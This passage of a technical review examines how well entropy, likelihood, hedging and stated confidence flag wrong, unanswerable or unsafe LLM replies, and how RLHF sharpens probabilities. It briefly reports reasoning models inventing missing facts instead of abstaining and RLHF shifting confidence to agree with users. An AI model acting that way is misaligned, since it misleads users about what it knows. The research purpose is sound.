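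The table gives average distances, in thousandths, over three sets of factual questions, and lower is better. The first column uses the model's single most likely answer as the summary. In the second, the model tries to describe its possible answers directly, and in the third it does so after step-by-step reasoning. In the last, it receives 20 of its own sampled answers before writing the description.

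| Model | Single answer | Direct summary | With reasoning | From 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

A plain answer conveyed these models' uncertainty better than their own descriptions of it did. This is partly because a single answer is already the ideal summary when all the samples agree, as they did on half of the questions with Qwen and 71% with Gemma. But the models also expressed doubt in the wrong places. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen's summary named several possibilities on 36% of questions even though its samples agreed. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did no better.

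The final version of the paper, *SelfReflect*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that explicit fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. Supplying the model with sampled answers did help, but hedges then lose their main practical advantage, which is that they don't require extra samples. An operator who has already generated 20 samples can compute semantic entropy from them.

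### Training a model to mark doubtful steps

If ordinary hedges are too rare and ambiguous, developers can train a model to use one word with a fixed meaning, as Guo and colleagues did with the "<uncertain>" marker described earlier. Software can find the marker without a hedge list and can't confuse it with politeness or a fact about side effects. The model can first use it anywhere in the reply, so a system can look something up before the model settles on an answer. However, the marker isn't spontaneous in the way InDU assumes, because the prompt explains it and the training rewards it.

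Training raised average accuracy on six sets of factual questions from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of this gain probably has little to do with uncertainty, since the share of replies that ended with a properly marked answer rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. On a separate test set, Guo and colleagues found that factual errors without a marker fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of wrong answers, while those with one rose from 35.0% to 80.1%. The average over the six datasets was much worse, with 41% of wrong answers still lacking a marker, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the questions.

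They also used the marker to decide when to search for evidence, and a small classifier on the model's internal activations made the final decision. On a development set, this combination flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before training. About one in six of the flagged answers was right. A system that declined all the flagged answers would avoid most errors and lose a modest number of correct answers, but unlike reading ordinary hedges, it would need access to the model's activations.

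On 500 questions from each of five datasets, the model trained to use the marker searched for evidence on 61.4% of questions and matched the reference answer exactly on 40.9%. The model that Guo and colleagues trained to state a numerical confidence searched less often, on 48.1% of questions, and matched slightly more often, on 41.6%. The original model matched on only 28.4%, even when it searched every time. The numerical confidence looks like the better choice for deciding whether to accept a finished answer, while the marker is more useful when the system can still intervene during the reasoning.

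## Does the best signal depend on the kind of failure?

Most of the studies above tested entropy and hedging separately, on different models and questions. Tomani and colleagues compared the two in Llama 2, with and without RLHF, on three failures: wrong answers, invented answers to unanswerable questions, and unsafe replies. They concluded that no single signal is best for all three. Signals computed from token probabilities worked for wrong answers and, after RLHF, for unsafe replies, while hedge words worked for unanswerable questions.

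The best signal seems to differ between wrong answers and unanswerable questions, at least for Llama 2. The safety result is more doubtful because the probabilities may only separate the model's standard refusals from its other responses.

### The Llama 2 experiments

Tomani and colleagues used the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The RLHF versions also had supervised tuning, so any difference from the base versions shows the combined effect of both stages. The safety test used only the 7-billion-parameter models and added Vicuna, the version with supervised tuning alone.

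The comparison covered the negative log-likelihood of a single reply, predictive entropy, semantic entropy and the hedge count (InDU). It left out stated confidence and mutual information, either of which might have outperformed the signals that did best.

Their formula for semantic entropy is unusual because it takes a plain average of the negative log-probabilities of the groups of meanings, so a group with most of the probability counts no more than a group with very little. If a model puts 0.9 on one meaning and 0.1 on another, the formula gives 1.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split, so the nearly certain model would look more uncertain than the undecided one. The ordinary entropy formula gives 0.33 and 0.69, respectively. Their score still ranked answers well on several datasets, but its results here may understate what semantic entropy can do.

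For wrong answers, the researchers used five datasets:

- TriviaQA, the trivia questions;
- SciQA, a set of scientific questions;
- CoQA, conversational questions about a passage that the prompt supplies;
- StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps;
- GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems.

They counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer. On 200 TriviaQA replies, this rule gave an accuracy of 85.0%, close to the 87.5% that human graders found. On 200 SciQA replies, it gave 65.0% while human graders found 77.0%, so the rule rejected a fair number of correct answers. Requiring an exact match would have given 14.5% on TriviaQA and 2.5% on SciQA, much further from the human figures.

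### Wrong answers

The table gives the AUROC of three signals for separating right from wrong answers. The means in the last row are calculated from the five datasets.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy, base | Semantic entropy, RLHF | Likelihood, base | Likelihood, RLHF | Hedge count, base | Hedge count, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| SciQA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
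| CoQA | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| StrategyQA | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Semantic entropy was the best signal on TriviaQA, SciQA and CoQA, before and after RLHF. Predictive entropy averaged 0.66 for the base models and 0.69 for the RLHF models, so grouping replies by meaning added little overall.

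The hedge count was close to chance on most datasets. On CoQA with RLHF it was slightly worse than chance, meaning right answers tended to contain more hedge words than wrong ones. The exception was StrategyQA, where the hedge count after RLHF (0.64) did as well as predictive entropy and slightly better than semantic entropy.

No signal worked well on GSM8K. One likely reason is that two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem can use different steps, so grouping whole replies by meaning may separate solutions that reach the same result. For such problems, an operator would do better to compare only the final numbers.

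RLHF made the models much more confident without making entropy less useful on average. On questions that the models answered wrongly in a separate test, mean predictive entropy was 10.3 for the base version and 4.6 for the RLHF version, which also gave fewer distinct answers when sampled repeatedly. A threshold tuned on the base version would therefore not work well for the RLHF version, even though entropy ranks the answers of both about equally well. The effect of RLHF varied widely by dataset, with entropy's ranking performance rising by 0.11 on StrategyQA and falling by 0.11 on CoQA.

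On TriviaQA, where declining uncertain answers clearly raised the RLHF model's accuracy, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.94 for both the base and RLHF models. On SciQA, the area rose from 0.77 to 0.83 with RLHF, though some of that gain may simply reflect better answers.

### How the grading can favour a signal

The largest change in the table is in likelihood, which rose from an average of 0.55 to 0.67 with RLHF. Part of this gain may come from reply length rather than better probabilities.

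*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed how length can distort an AUROC. If a grader's mistakes are unrelated to the signal, they only add noise and at worst pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If the mistakes and the signal both depend on length, the mistakes systematically raise or lower the signal's AUROC.

Suppose that 100 answers are right and 100 are wrong, and that half of each group are short and half long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a signal that ranks short answers above long ones has an AUROC of 0.50. If the grader marks 20 of the 50 long right answers as wrong, the signal's measured AUROC rises to 0.60.

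Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of grading replies on four models and four datasets, and found that the ranking of eight signals changed with the grader. Reply length alone was a competitive signal when the grader measured word overlap or vector similarity, but it came last when a language model did the grading. The language-model graders agreed most closely with human annotators on 450 replies.

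The grading rule in the Llama 2 experiments probably has the opposite bias. Long replies have more chances to contain the reference answer, but they also tend to have a higher negative log-likelihood when it isn't divided by length, so they count as more uncertain. This would make likelihood look like a worse signal than it is, especially in a base model that keeps writing after it has answered. On wrongly answered questions, the base model's replies had a much higher average negative log-likelihood than the RLHF model's (25.3 compared with 11.2), which could mean they were longer, less confident or both. RLHF may have improved this signal partly by making the model stop sooner.

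### Unanswerable questions

For the second failure, Tomani and colleagues used SelfAware, a dataset that pairs five categories of unanswerable question with similar answerable ones. They asked how well each signal separates unanswerable questions from all answerable ones, and then from only those that the model had answered wrongly. The AUROCs were:

| Comparison with unanswerable questions | Version | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Likelihood | Hedge count |
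|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answerable questions | Base | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| All answerable questions | RLHF | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Wrongly answered questions | Base | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Wrongly answered questions | RLHF | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The hedge count is clearly the best signal here. The RLHF model used an average of 4.79 hedge words on unanswerable questions and 1.92 on questions it got wrong, while its entropy was about the same on both. Llama 2's hedges therefore seem to depend more on the kind of question than on whether the model knows the answer, which would explain why they are so poor at detecting wrong answers.

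RLHF helped only a little. The base model already used 4.41 hedge words on unanswerable questions and 1.75 on questions it answered wrongly, a gap almost as large as the gap with RLHF. It probably learned to hedge this way from ordinary text, in which people write cautiously about the future or the meaning of life.

With a suitable threshold, the hedge count caught about half of the unanswerable questions while wrongly declining 10% of the answerable ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If they make up 50 of every 1,000 questions, the system declines 25 of them along with 95 answerable ones. If they make up 500, it declines 250 of them and 50 answerable ones. Few services receive that many unanswerable questions, so in ordinary use most declined questions would probably have had answers.

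A deeper problem is that the test labels each question by whether it has an answer and ignores what the model replied. If a model always points out that Einstein died long before the iPhone existed, its semantic entropy is zero. The test counts this as a failure to detect an unanswerable question, even though the reply is good and there is no invented answer to prevent. A reply such as "It's unclear, and we may never know" counts as a success because it contains hedge words, but the model has already abstained without any threshold.

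Tomani and colleagues write that hedging can avoid 50% of hallucinations, but they showed only that it identifies half of the unanswerable questions. To learn how many invented answers it prevents, someone would have to grade the replies and calculate the AUROC for separating invented answers from acceptable ones. Entropy might do better on that test, since an invented detail is more likely to vary between samples than a correct objection to the question is.

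### Unsafe replies

The safety test used two sets of malicious prompts, AttaQ and AutoDAN. The AUROC now measures how well a signal separates safe from unsafe replies:

| Signal | AttaQ, base | AttaQ, supervised tuning only | AttaQ, RLHF | AutoDAN, base | AutoDAN, supervised tuning only | AutoDAN, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
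| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Likelihood | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Hedge count | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The three probability signals scored between 0.77 and 0.99 with RLHF and at most 0.68 without it. On AutoDAN, semantic entropy was strongly reversed in the base model, where unsafe replies usually had lower entropy than safe ones.

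The increase in safety of "70% up to 99%" claimed in the paper's abstract refers to the share of unsafe replies that a likelihood threshold would catch. The threshold would also withhold 10% of safe replies on AutoDAN, where it catches 99% of unsafe ones, and 30% of safe replies on AttaQ, where it catches 70%.

The RLHF model was already safe on about 92% of these prompts, so the threshold would withhold more safe replies than unsafe ones. Of 1,000 replies to AttaQ prompts, about 79 would be unsafe, and the threshold would withhold 55 of those along with 276 safe replies. Of 1,000 replies to AutoDAN prompts, it would withhold about 74 unsafe replies and 93 safe ones. Declining only the most uncertain 10% of replies raised the share of safe replies from 92.1% to 95.1% on AttaQ and from 92.5% to 99.4% on AutoDAN.

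Withholding a safe reply to a malicious prompt may do little harm, because most such replies are refusals anyway. Withholding answers to ordinary requests would matter more, but the test doesn't include any. A long, helpful answer to a harmless question also has a high negative log-likelihood, so a threshold chosen on malicious prompts could block a large share of ordinary answers.

### Stock refusals as an explanation

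Tomani and colleagues take the high scores to mean that RLHF makes a model more aware of uncertainty about safety. A simpler hypothesis is that RLHF taught Llama 2 a few standard refusals, which are easy to detect by likelihood because they are short and predictable. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, and a harmful reply has 300 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. Their negative log-likelihoods are 0.6 and 31.6, so almost any threshold separates them, whatever the model has learned about harm.

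The grading makes this more likely, because the main results use a keyword rule that looks for typical refusal phrases. The rule and the likelihood signal may both be detecting the same phrases, the kind of shared dependence that Santilli and colleagues warn about. Under this explanation, the base version and Vicuna would do badly because they have no refusal that they repeat so reliably.

Two other papers offer indirect support. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that safe refusals have low entropy from the first tokens onwards, while unsafe replies have higher and more variable entropy. The comparison is token by token, so length can't be the only reason for the difference. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training models on a stock refusal statement followed by a reason with training them on the reason alone. The stock statements lowered first-token entropy on both harmful prompts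 and harmless prompts that look harmful. Low entropy can therefore come from a memorised opening, and it may accompany a mistaken refusal as easily as a justified one.

Changing the grader also changes which signal wins. Tomani and colleagues graded the AttaQ replies again with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that flags unsafe text. With the RLHF model, the results were:

| Signal | Keyword grading | Llama Guard grading |
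|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Likelihood | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Hedge count | 0.51 | 0.92 |

On AttaQ, hedge words are useless for safety with one grader but among the best signals with the other. The researchers preferred the keyword rule because it agreed with human judges on AutoDAN, where Llama Guard rated every reply safe and the judges found 7.5% unsafe. They did not report a similar check on AttaQ. If Llama Guard was equally lenient there, its scores may rest on very few replies rated unsafe.

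A better test would compare safe and unsafe replies of similar length, include harmful replies that open with an apology, and measure how many ordinary requests the threshold blocks. Until someone does this, the result is a reason to try likelihood as an extra, low-compute filter on a model with rigid refusals, but it is weak evidence that a model's uncertainty tracks harm.

### Hedging on newer models

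The poor results for hedging on wrong answers may be specific to Llama 2, to counting words, or to leaving the model to hedge unprompted. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) changed all three conditions. It tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with about 12,000 questions, and found that hedging was on average the best of the three signals it compared.

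Their prompt asked each model for a short analysis, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge the answer if it was uncertain. They computed three signals from the same reply:

- the length-normalised probability of the whole reply;
- the confidence number;
- the degree of hedging, as rated by a second language model after the researchers had removed the number.

Prompted hedges are closer to stated confidence than to the spontaneous hedges that InDU counts, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that Llama 2's ordinary hedges don't help identify wrong answers. It suggests that a model can express useful information through its wording when prompted to.

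The study also compares base and tuned versions of the same models, which is rare. It includes six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, each as a base model, a post-trained model, and a post-trained model in "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before it answers. Tao and colleagues describe the post-training as instruction tuning and DPO, which optimises for preferences without a separate reward model. The AUROCs below are averages over the six sizes.

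| Signal | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Stated number | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Rated hedging | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Post-training improved the two numerical signals and left hedging almost unchanged. In thinking mode, token probability overtook hedging at five of the six model sizes, so the paper's claim that hedging consistently outperforms the alternatives doesn't hold for reasoning models in this family.

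The paper also says that post-training improved calibration for all three signals, but in its own figures the calibration error of token probability rose at all six model sizes, for example from 0.435 to 0.539 at 1.7 billion parameters. The AUROC of token probability still rose at five of the six sizes. As with Llama 2, tuning damaged the scale of the probabilities more than their order.

Much of hedging's advantage comes from weak models. The smallest Qwen3 models often ignored the required format or expressed no uncertainty. The second model tended to rate such replies as highly uncertain, and many were wrong. Tao and colleagues recognise that this makes hedging look better than it is. In these cases the signal detected a failure to follow instructions, which is useful to an operator but has little to do with the model's uncertainty.

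With stronger models, the stated number did about as well. Both signals scored 0.748 with GPT-4.1, and the stated number scored slightly higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.755 against 0.747) and DeepSeek's reasoning model (0.776 against 0.741).

Sampling also caught up as models grew. In an additional test on post-trained Qwen3 models, the researchers drew ten more answers to each question and measured how many contradicted the original, which is close in spirit to entropy. The AUROCs were:

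| Parameters | Disagreement among samples | Rated hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.628 | 0.763 |
| 4 billion | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| 8 billion | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| 14 billion | 0.768 | 0.723 |
| 32 billion | 0.817 | 0.705 |

In 2025, variation among samples was still the better signal for wrong answers from a capable model, but it required ten extra replies. Rated hedging is a reasonable substitute when that is too many.

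The comparisons also exclude replies from which the researchers could not extract an answer or a confidence level, about 17% on average. Reasoning models often ran out of space before they answered, presumably on the harder questions, so the scores in thinking mode may reflect an easier set of questions.

Across the 80 models, the AUROC of hedging was over 10% higher on mathematics, biology, health and physics than on law, philosophy, history and psychology. This is nearly the reverse of the Llama 2 results, where the signals did worst on arithmetic. Newer models may detect errors in their calculations, and they had a chance to do so here because they were prompted to work step by step. An operator can't assume that one signal will be best for every kind of wrong answer.

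### Several kinds of unanswerable question

SelfAware gives one score for all its unanswerable questions. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, left it out of their benchmark because its questions aren't labelled by type, and their results show how much an overall score can hide. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. The questions fall into six types:

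- the answer is unknown to anyone;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer has changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine;
- the user's intention is unclear.

The benchmark uses a language model to judge whether each reply abstains, without computing a signal or setting a threshold. Abstaining includes expressing uncertainty, adding caveats, asking for clarification or objecting to the premise. Like InDU, the benchmark tests what models express in ordinary replies, but it uses a better detector than a word count. The judge's decisions matched human annotations 88% of the time. However, its prompt included the label showing whether abstention was appropriate, which may have inflated the models' scores somewhat.

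The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. Models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered. A system that relies on hedges would therefore catch many questions like the one about Einstein's iPhone but miss most cases in which a doctor has left out the symptoms. The missed medical cases are more dangerous because the reply looks like ordinary medical advice.

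Larger models were hardly better. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had average recalls of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, 0.71.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 series of models to see which stage of training teaches abstention. Its developers released a version after each stage, all built from the base version of Llama 3.1, so comparing these versions separates the effects of the stages better than comparing Llama 2 with Vicuna does.

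| Stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Preference optimisation raised recall by ten points at both model sizes, more than any other stage. This fits the small improvement in hedging that Tomani and colleagues found after RLHF, and the idea that human raters reward replies that recognise obviously unanswerable questions. But on questions with missing context, supervised tuning made the 8-billion-parameter model much worse than the base version, perhaps because its training data contained few such questions. Some of the apparent gain on other questions may come from familiarity, since the tuning data included training examples from one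 of the benchmark's datasets.

### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues also report that reasoning training reduced abstention recall by an average of 24 percentage points across two pairs of models. Recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for a version trained to reason like DeepSeek R1, and from 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.43 for the reasoning model s1.1. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points, respectively. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their reasoning contained expressions of doubt.

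Reinforcement learning didn't necessarily cause the large drops. The DeepSeek version is a Llama model distilled from R1, and the stage of Tülu 3 that did use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered recall by only one or two points. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. How a model is trained seems to matter more than whether it is a reasoning model, but all these models are at least a generation old.

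Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

The reasoning text contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did. When the judge also read the reasoning, recall rose but precision fell, especially for s1.1, which learned to write self-questioning words such as "Wait". *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but don't abstain when it can't. For such models, counting hedges only in the final answer would miss uncertainty expressed in the reasoning. A system that can read the reasoning could use those hedges, though it would first have to learn which ones are only habitual wording.

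## Does RLHF erase the information in the probabilities or only rescale it?

After RLHF, Llama 2's entropy on questions it got wrong fell by more than half, but entropy still ranked its answers about as well as before. One hypothesis is that preference tuning erases the information in a model's probabilities, and another is that it only rescales the probabilities.

Under the erasure hypothesis, RLHF makes the probabilities reflect how highly the reward model scores a reply instead of how likely the answer is to be right. No correction could then recover that information, so an operator would need a different signal or model. Under the rescaling hypothesis, RLHF pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 but mostly preserves their order. An operator could then keep using the probabilities after choosing a new threshold or correcting their scale with some labelled questions.

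RLHF could make a model poorly calibrated either by erasing the information in its probabilities or by rescaling it, so poor calibration alone doesn't show which happened. More useful evidence is whether answers with higher probabilities are still more often correct, and whether a simple correction restores the old scale.

### The distribution that RLHF aims for

Developers who use RLHF usually don't maximise the reward alone, since the model could then drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the version with supervised tuning. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for reply y, π(y) the new probability and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

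E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). This is greatest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

RLHF therefore multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends on the reward. If one reply's reward is higher than another's by β, the odds of the first reply over the second increase by a factor of e, about 2.7. If every reply to a question has the same reward, the probabilities don't change. DPO aims for the same optimum.

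What happens to the information depends on the reward. Suppose that the reward rises linearly with the old log-probability, so that r(y) = a log π₀(y) + b. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + a/β).

The new model's probabilities are the old ones raised to a power and rescaled to sum to 1. A lower temperature does the same to a choice between fixed options, because temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T. If a is 2β, the power is 3, which corresponds to a temperature of one third. Applying a temperature of 3 to the new model restores the old probabilities exactly. A real reward might behave roughly like this if raters prefer correct answers and the starting model already gives correct answers more probability.

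A reward for style or confidence can change the order of the answers' probabilities. Suppose the starting model replies "Probably 1997" with a probability of 0.7 and "It was 1998" with a probability of 0.3, and the reward model scores the plain statement higher by 2β. The odds of 1998 against 1997 rise from 0.43 to 3.17, so the probability of 1998 rises from 0.30 to 0.76. Adjusting the temperature can't restore the old order, because it never changes which answer is most likely. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested favoured plain statements over hedges. Sycophancy could have a similar effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that RLHF can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

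Even if RLHF reorders the probabilities unpredictably, the original information is recoverable in principle. Anyone who knew the rewards and β could divide each new probability by exp(r(y)/β) and renormalize to get the old distribution back. Operators rarely know either, so for them an unpredictable reordering is as bad as erasure.

The formula describes a theoretical optimum. A real training run stops before reaching it and adjusts one network for all questions at once, so only experiments can show whether RLHF mainly erases the information in the probabilities or mainly rescales it.

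### How sharpening affects each signal

Even a fully reversible change, such as cubing the probabilities and dividing by their sum, can matter a lot. If two questions have two possible answers each, the starting model might give its preferred answer a probability of 0.90 on one and 0.99 on the other. Cubing turns 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.729 and 0.001, and dividing by their sum gives 0.9986 for the preferred answer. The same calculation turns 0.99 into 0.999999.

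| Probability before | Probability after | Chance that ten samples agree, before | Chance that ten samples agree, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9986 | 35% | 98.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.999999 | 90% | 99.999% |

The exact probabilities keep their order, so a threshold between 0.9986 and 0.999999 still separates the two questions, but sampled entropy no longer does. Before sharpening, ten samples would often disagree on the first question and seldom on the second. Afterwards they almost always agree on both, so their entropy is almost always zero. Taking more samples helps little, because even 50 samples all agree on the first question 93% of the time. An operator would need 730 samples on average to see one different answer.

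This loss of diversity affects every signal that depends on variation among samples, including semantic entropy and repeated prompting. It may explain why semantic entropy did worse with instruct models than with base models in the tests by Tomov and colleagues, and why so many of the answers studied by Phillips and colleagues had almost exactly zero entropy. The token probabilities can still contain the information even when none of it shows up in ten samples.

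With more than two options, sharpening can also change how questions rank by the probability of their leading answers. For example, one question might have a leading answer at 0.50, a rival at 0.49 and a third option at 0.01, while another has a leading answer at 0.45 and five rivals at 0.11 each. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the leading ones to about 0.52 and 0.93. An operator who accepts answers above 0.8 would now accept the second question's answer, although the starting model gave it a probability below 0.5.

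Exact entropy also reverses the order of the two questions. It falls from 0.74 to 0.69 nats on the first and from 1.57 to 0.36 on the second, so the second question, which had the higher entropy, now has much the lower. This happens because cubing shrinks the combined probability of many small rivals far more than the probability of one large rival. An operator can recover the original order by taking cube roots and rescaling them, but only if they can read the probabilities of all the options, not just that of the chosen answer.

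Temperature scaling is the standard correction for a sharpened model. The operator finds the single temperature that gives the best-calibrated probabilities on labelled questions, then applies it to all later questions. This works well for a multiple-choice exam, where the software compares the probabilities of only a few answer letters.

Sampling at a high temperature to restore diversity in open answers is much riskier. Suppose at one step the right word has a probability of 0.999 and a thousand irrelevant tokens have a probability of one millionth each. At a temperature of 3, the right word's weight is about 1 and each irrelevant token's is 0.01, so the irrelevant tokens together are ten times as likely as the right word. P(True) avoids this problem because it compares only the tokens for two fixed verdicts.

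### Early results on calibration

Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022, in what they called a quick experiment. Their base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but a version tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. The RLHF model therefore behaved roughly as if training had raised the base model's probabilities to the power of 2.5. If RLHF had scrambled the order of the answers' probabilities, the same temperature would probably not have worked on all three. They warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

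Later papers usually cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that RLHF damages calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, for example, cites it for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. This claim is compatible with pure rescaling. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the two-option questions that it answers with a confidence of 0.90. Cubing both probabilities and renormalizing them raises its confidence to 0.9986, while its accuracy stays at 90%. The model becomes overconfident by about ten percentage points, although the order of its answers doesn't change.

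Later work treats the damage to calibration as at least partly repairable. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues describe poor calibration as a problem across models and alignment methods, and they distinguish a calibratable regime from a non-calibratable one. To restore calibration, they fine-tune the model further with a loss term that penalises calibration error.

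Prompt format complicates comparisons between base and tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested tuned models only in the chat format, in which the model plays an assistant replying to a user. Such replies often begin with "Certainly" or "Sure", and the probability of that opening word has little to do with whether the answer is right. Testing a base model on plain text and a tuned model in a chat therefore mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of format. Instruction-tuned models are also significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

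### Calibration over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether sampled answers to open questions are calibrated, which Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF test didn't show. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and defined semantic confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group's answer is right.

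Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why a base model should be calibrated when nobody trained it to be. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on some questions but answers only 60% of them correctly. It could reduce its training loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its preferred answer to those questions. Training on text should already have made such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss, but give only partial theoretical support for the claim that training leaves no such adjustment available.

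The adjustment in their proof multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales the result, as RLHF does at its optimum. But the factor in RLHF is meant to increase reward rather than to reduce the loss on text. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, though it doesn't rule it out.

In over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. Small base models were no worse than large ones. Many of the instruct models were badly calibrated and typically overconfident.

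Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B as a base model, after supervised tuning, and after supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because supervised tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. It also suggests that the preference stage caused most of the miscalibration in this model family.

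Base models, which have had no preference tuning, can also be miscalibrated. They were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. Their most common answer was often right, but it made up only a modest share of the samples because different attempts went wrong in different ways. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the miscalibration arises because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it.

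All these results concern calibration. They show that tuning makes a model's samples agree with each other more often than its accuracy justifies, as sharpening predicts, but they don't show whether tuning preserved the ranking of questions by confidence.

### The stage comparison in four open recipes

The most direct evidence on order comes from models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared the supervised and preference-optimised versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered the same 500 multiple-choice questions, each with the options in four different arrangements to reduce any bias towards a particular letter.

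Overconfidence is the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. It rose by 0.093 on average between the two stages, while accuracy hardly changed. The table also gives the temperature that best corrected each version and the change in AUROC after temperature scaling.

| Model | Change in overconfidence | Temperature, supervised | Temperature, preference-optimised | Change in AUROC |
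|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +0.078 | 2.19 | 3.57 | −0.015 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.135 | 1.49 | 2.66 | −0.008 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.064 | 2.13 | 3.12 | −0.016 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +0.094 | 1.95 | 3.14 | +0.007 |

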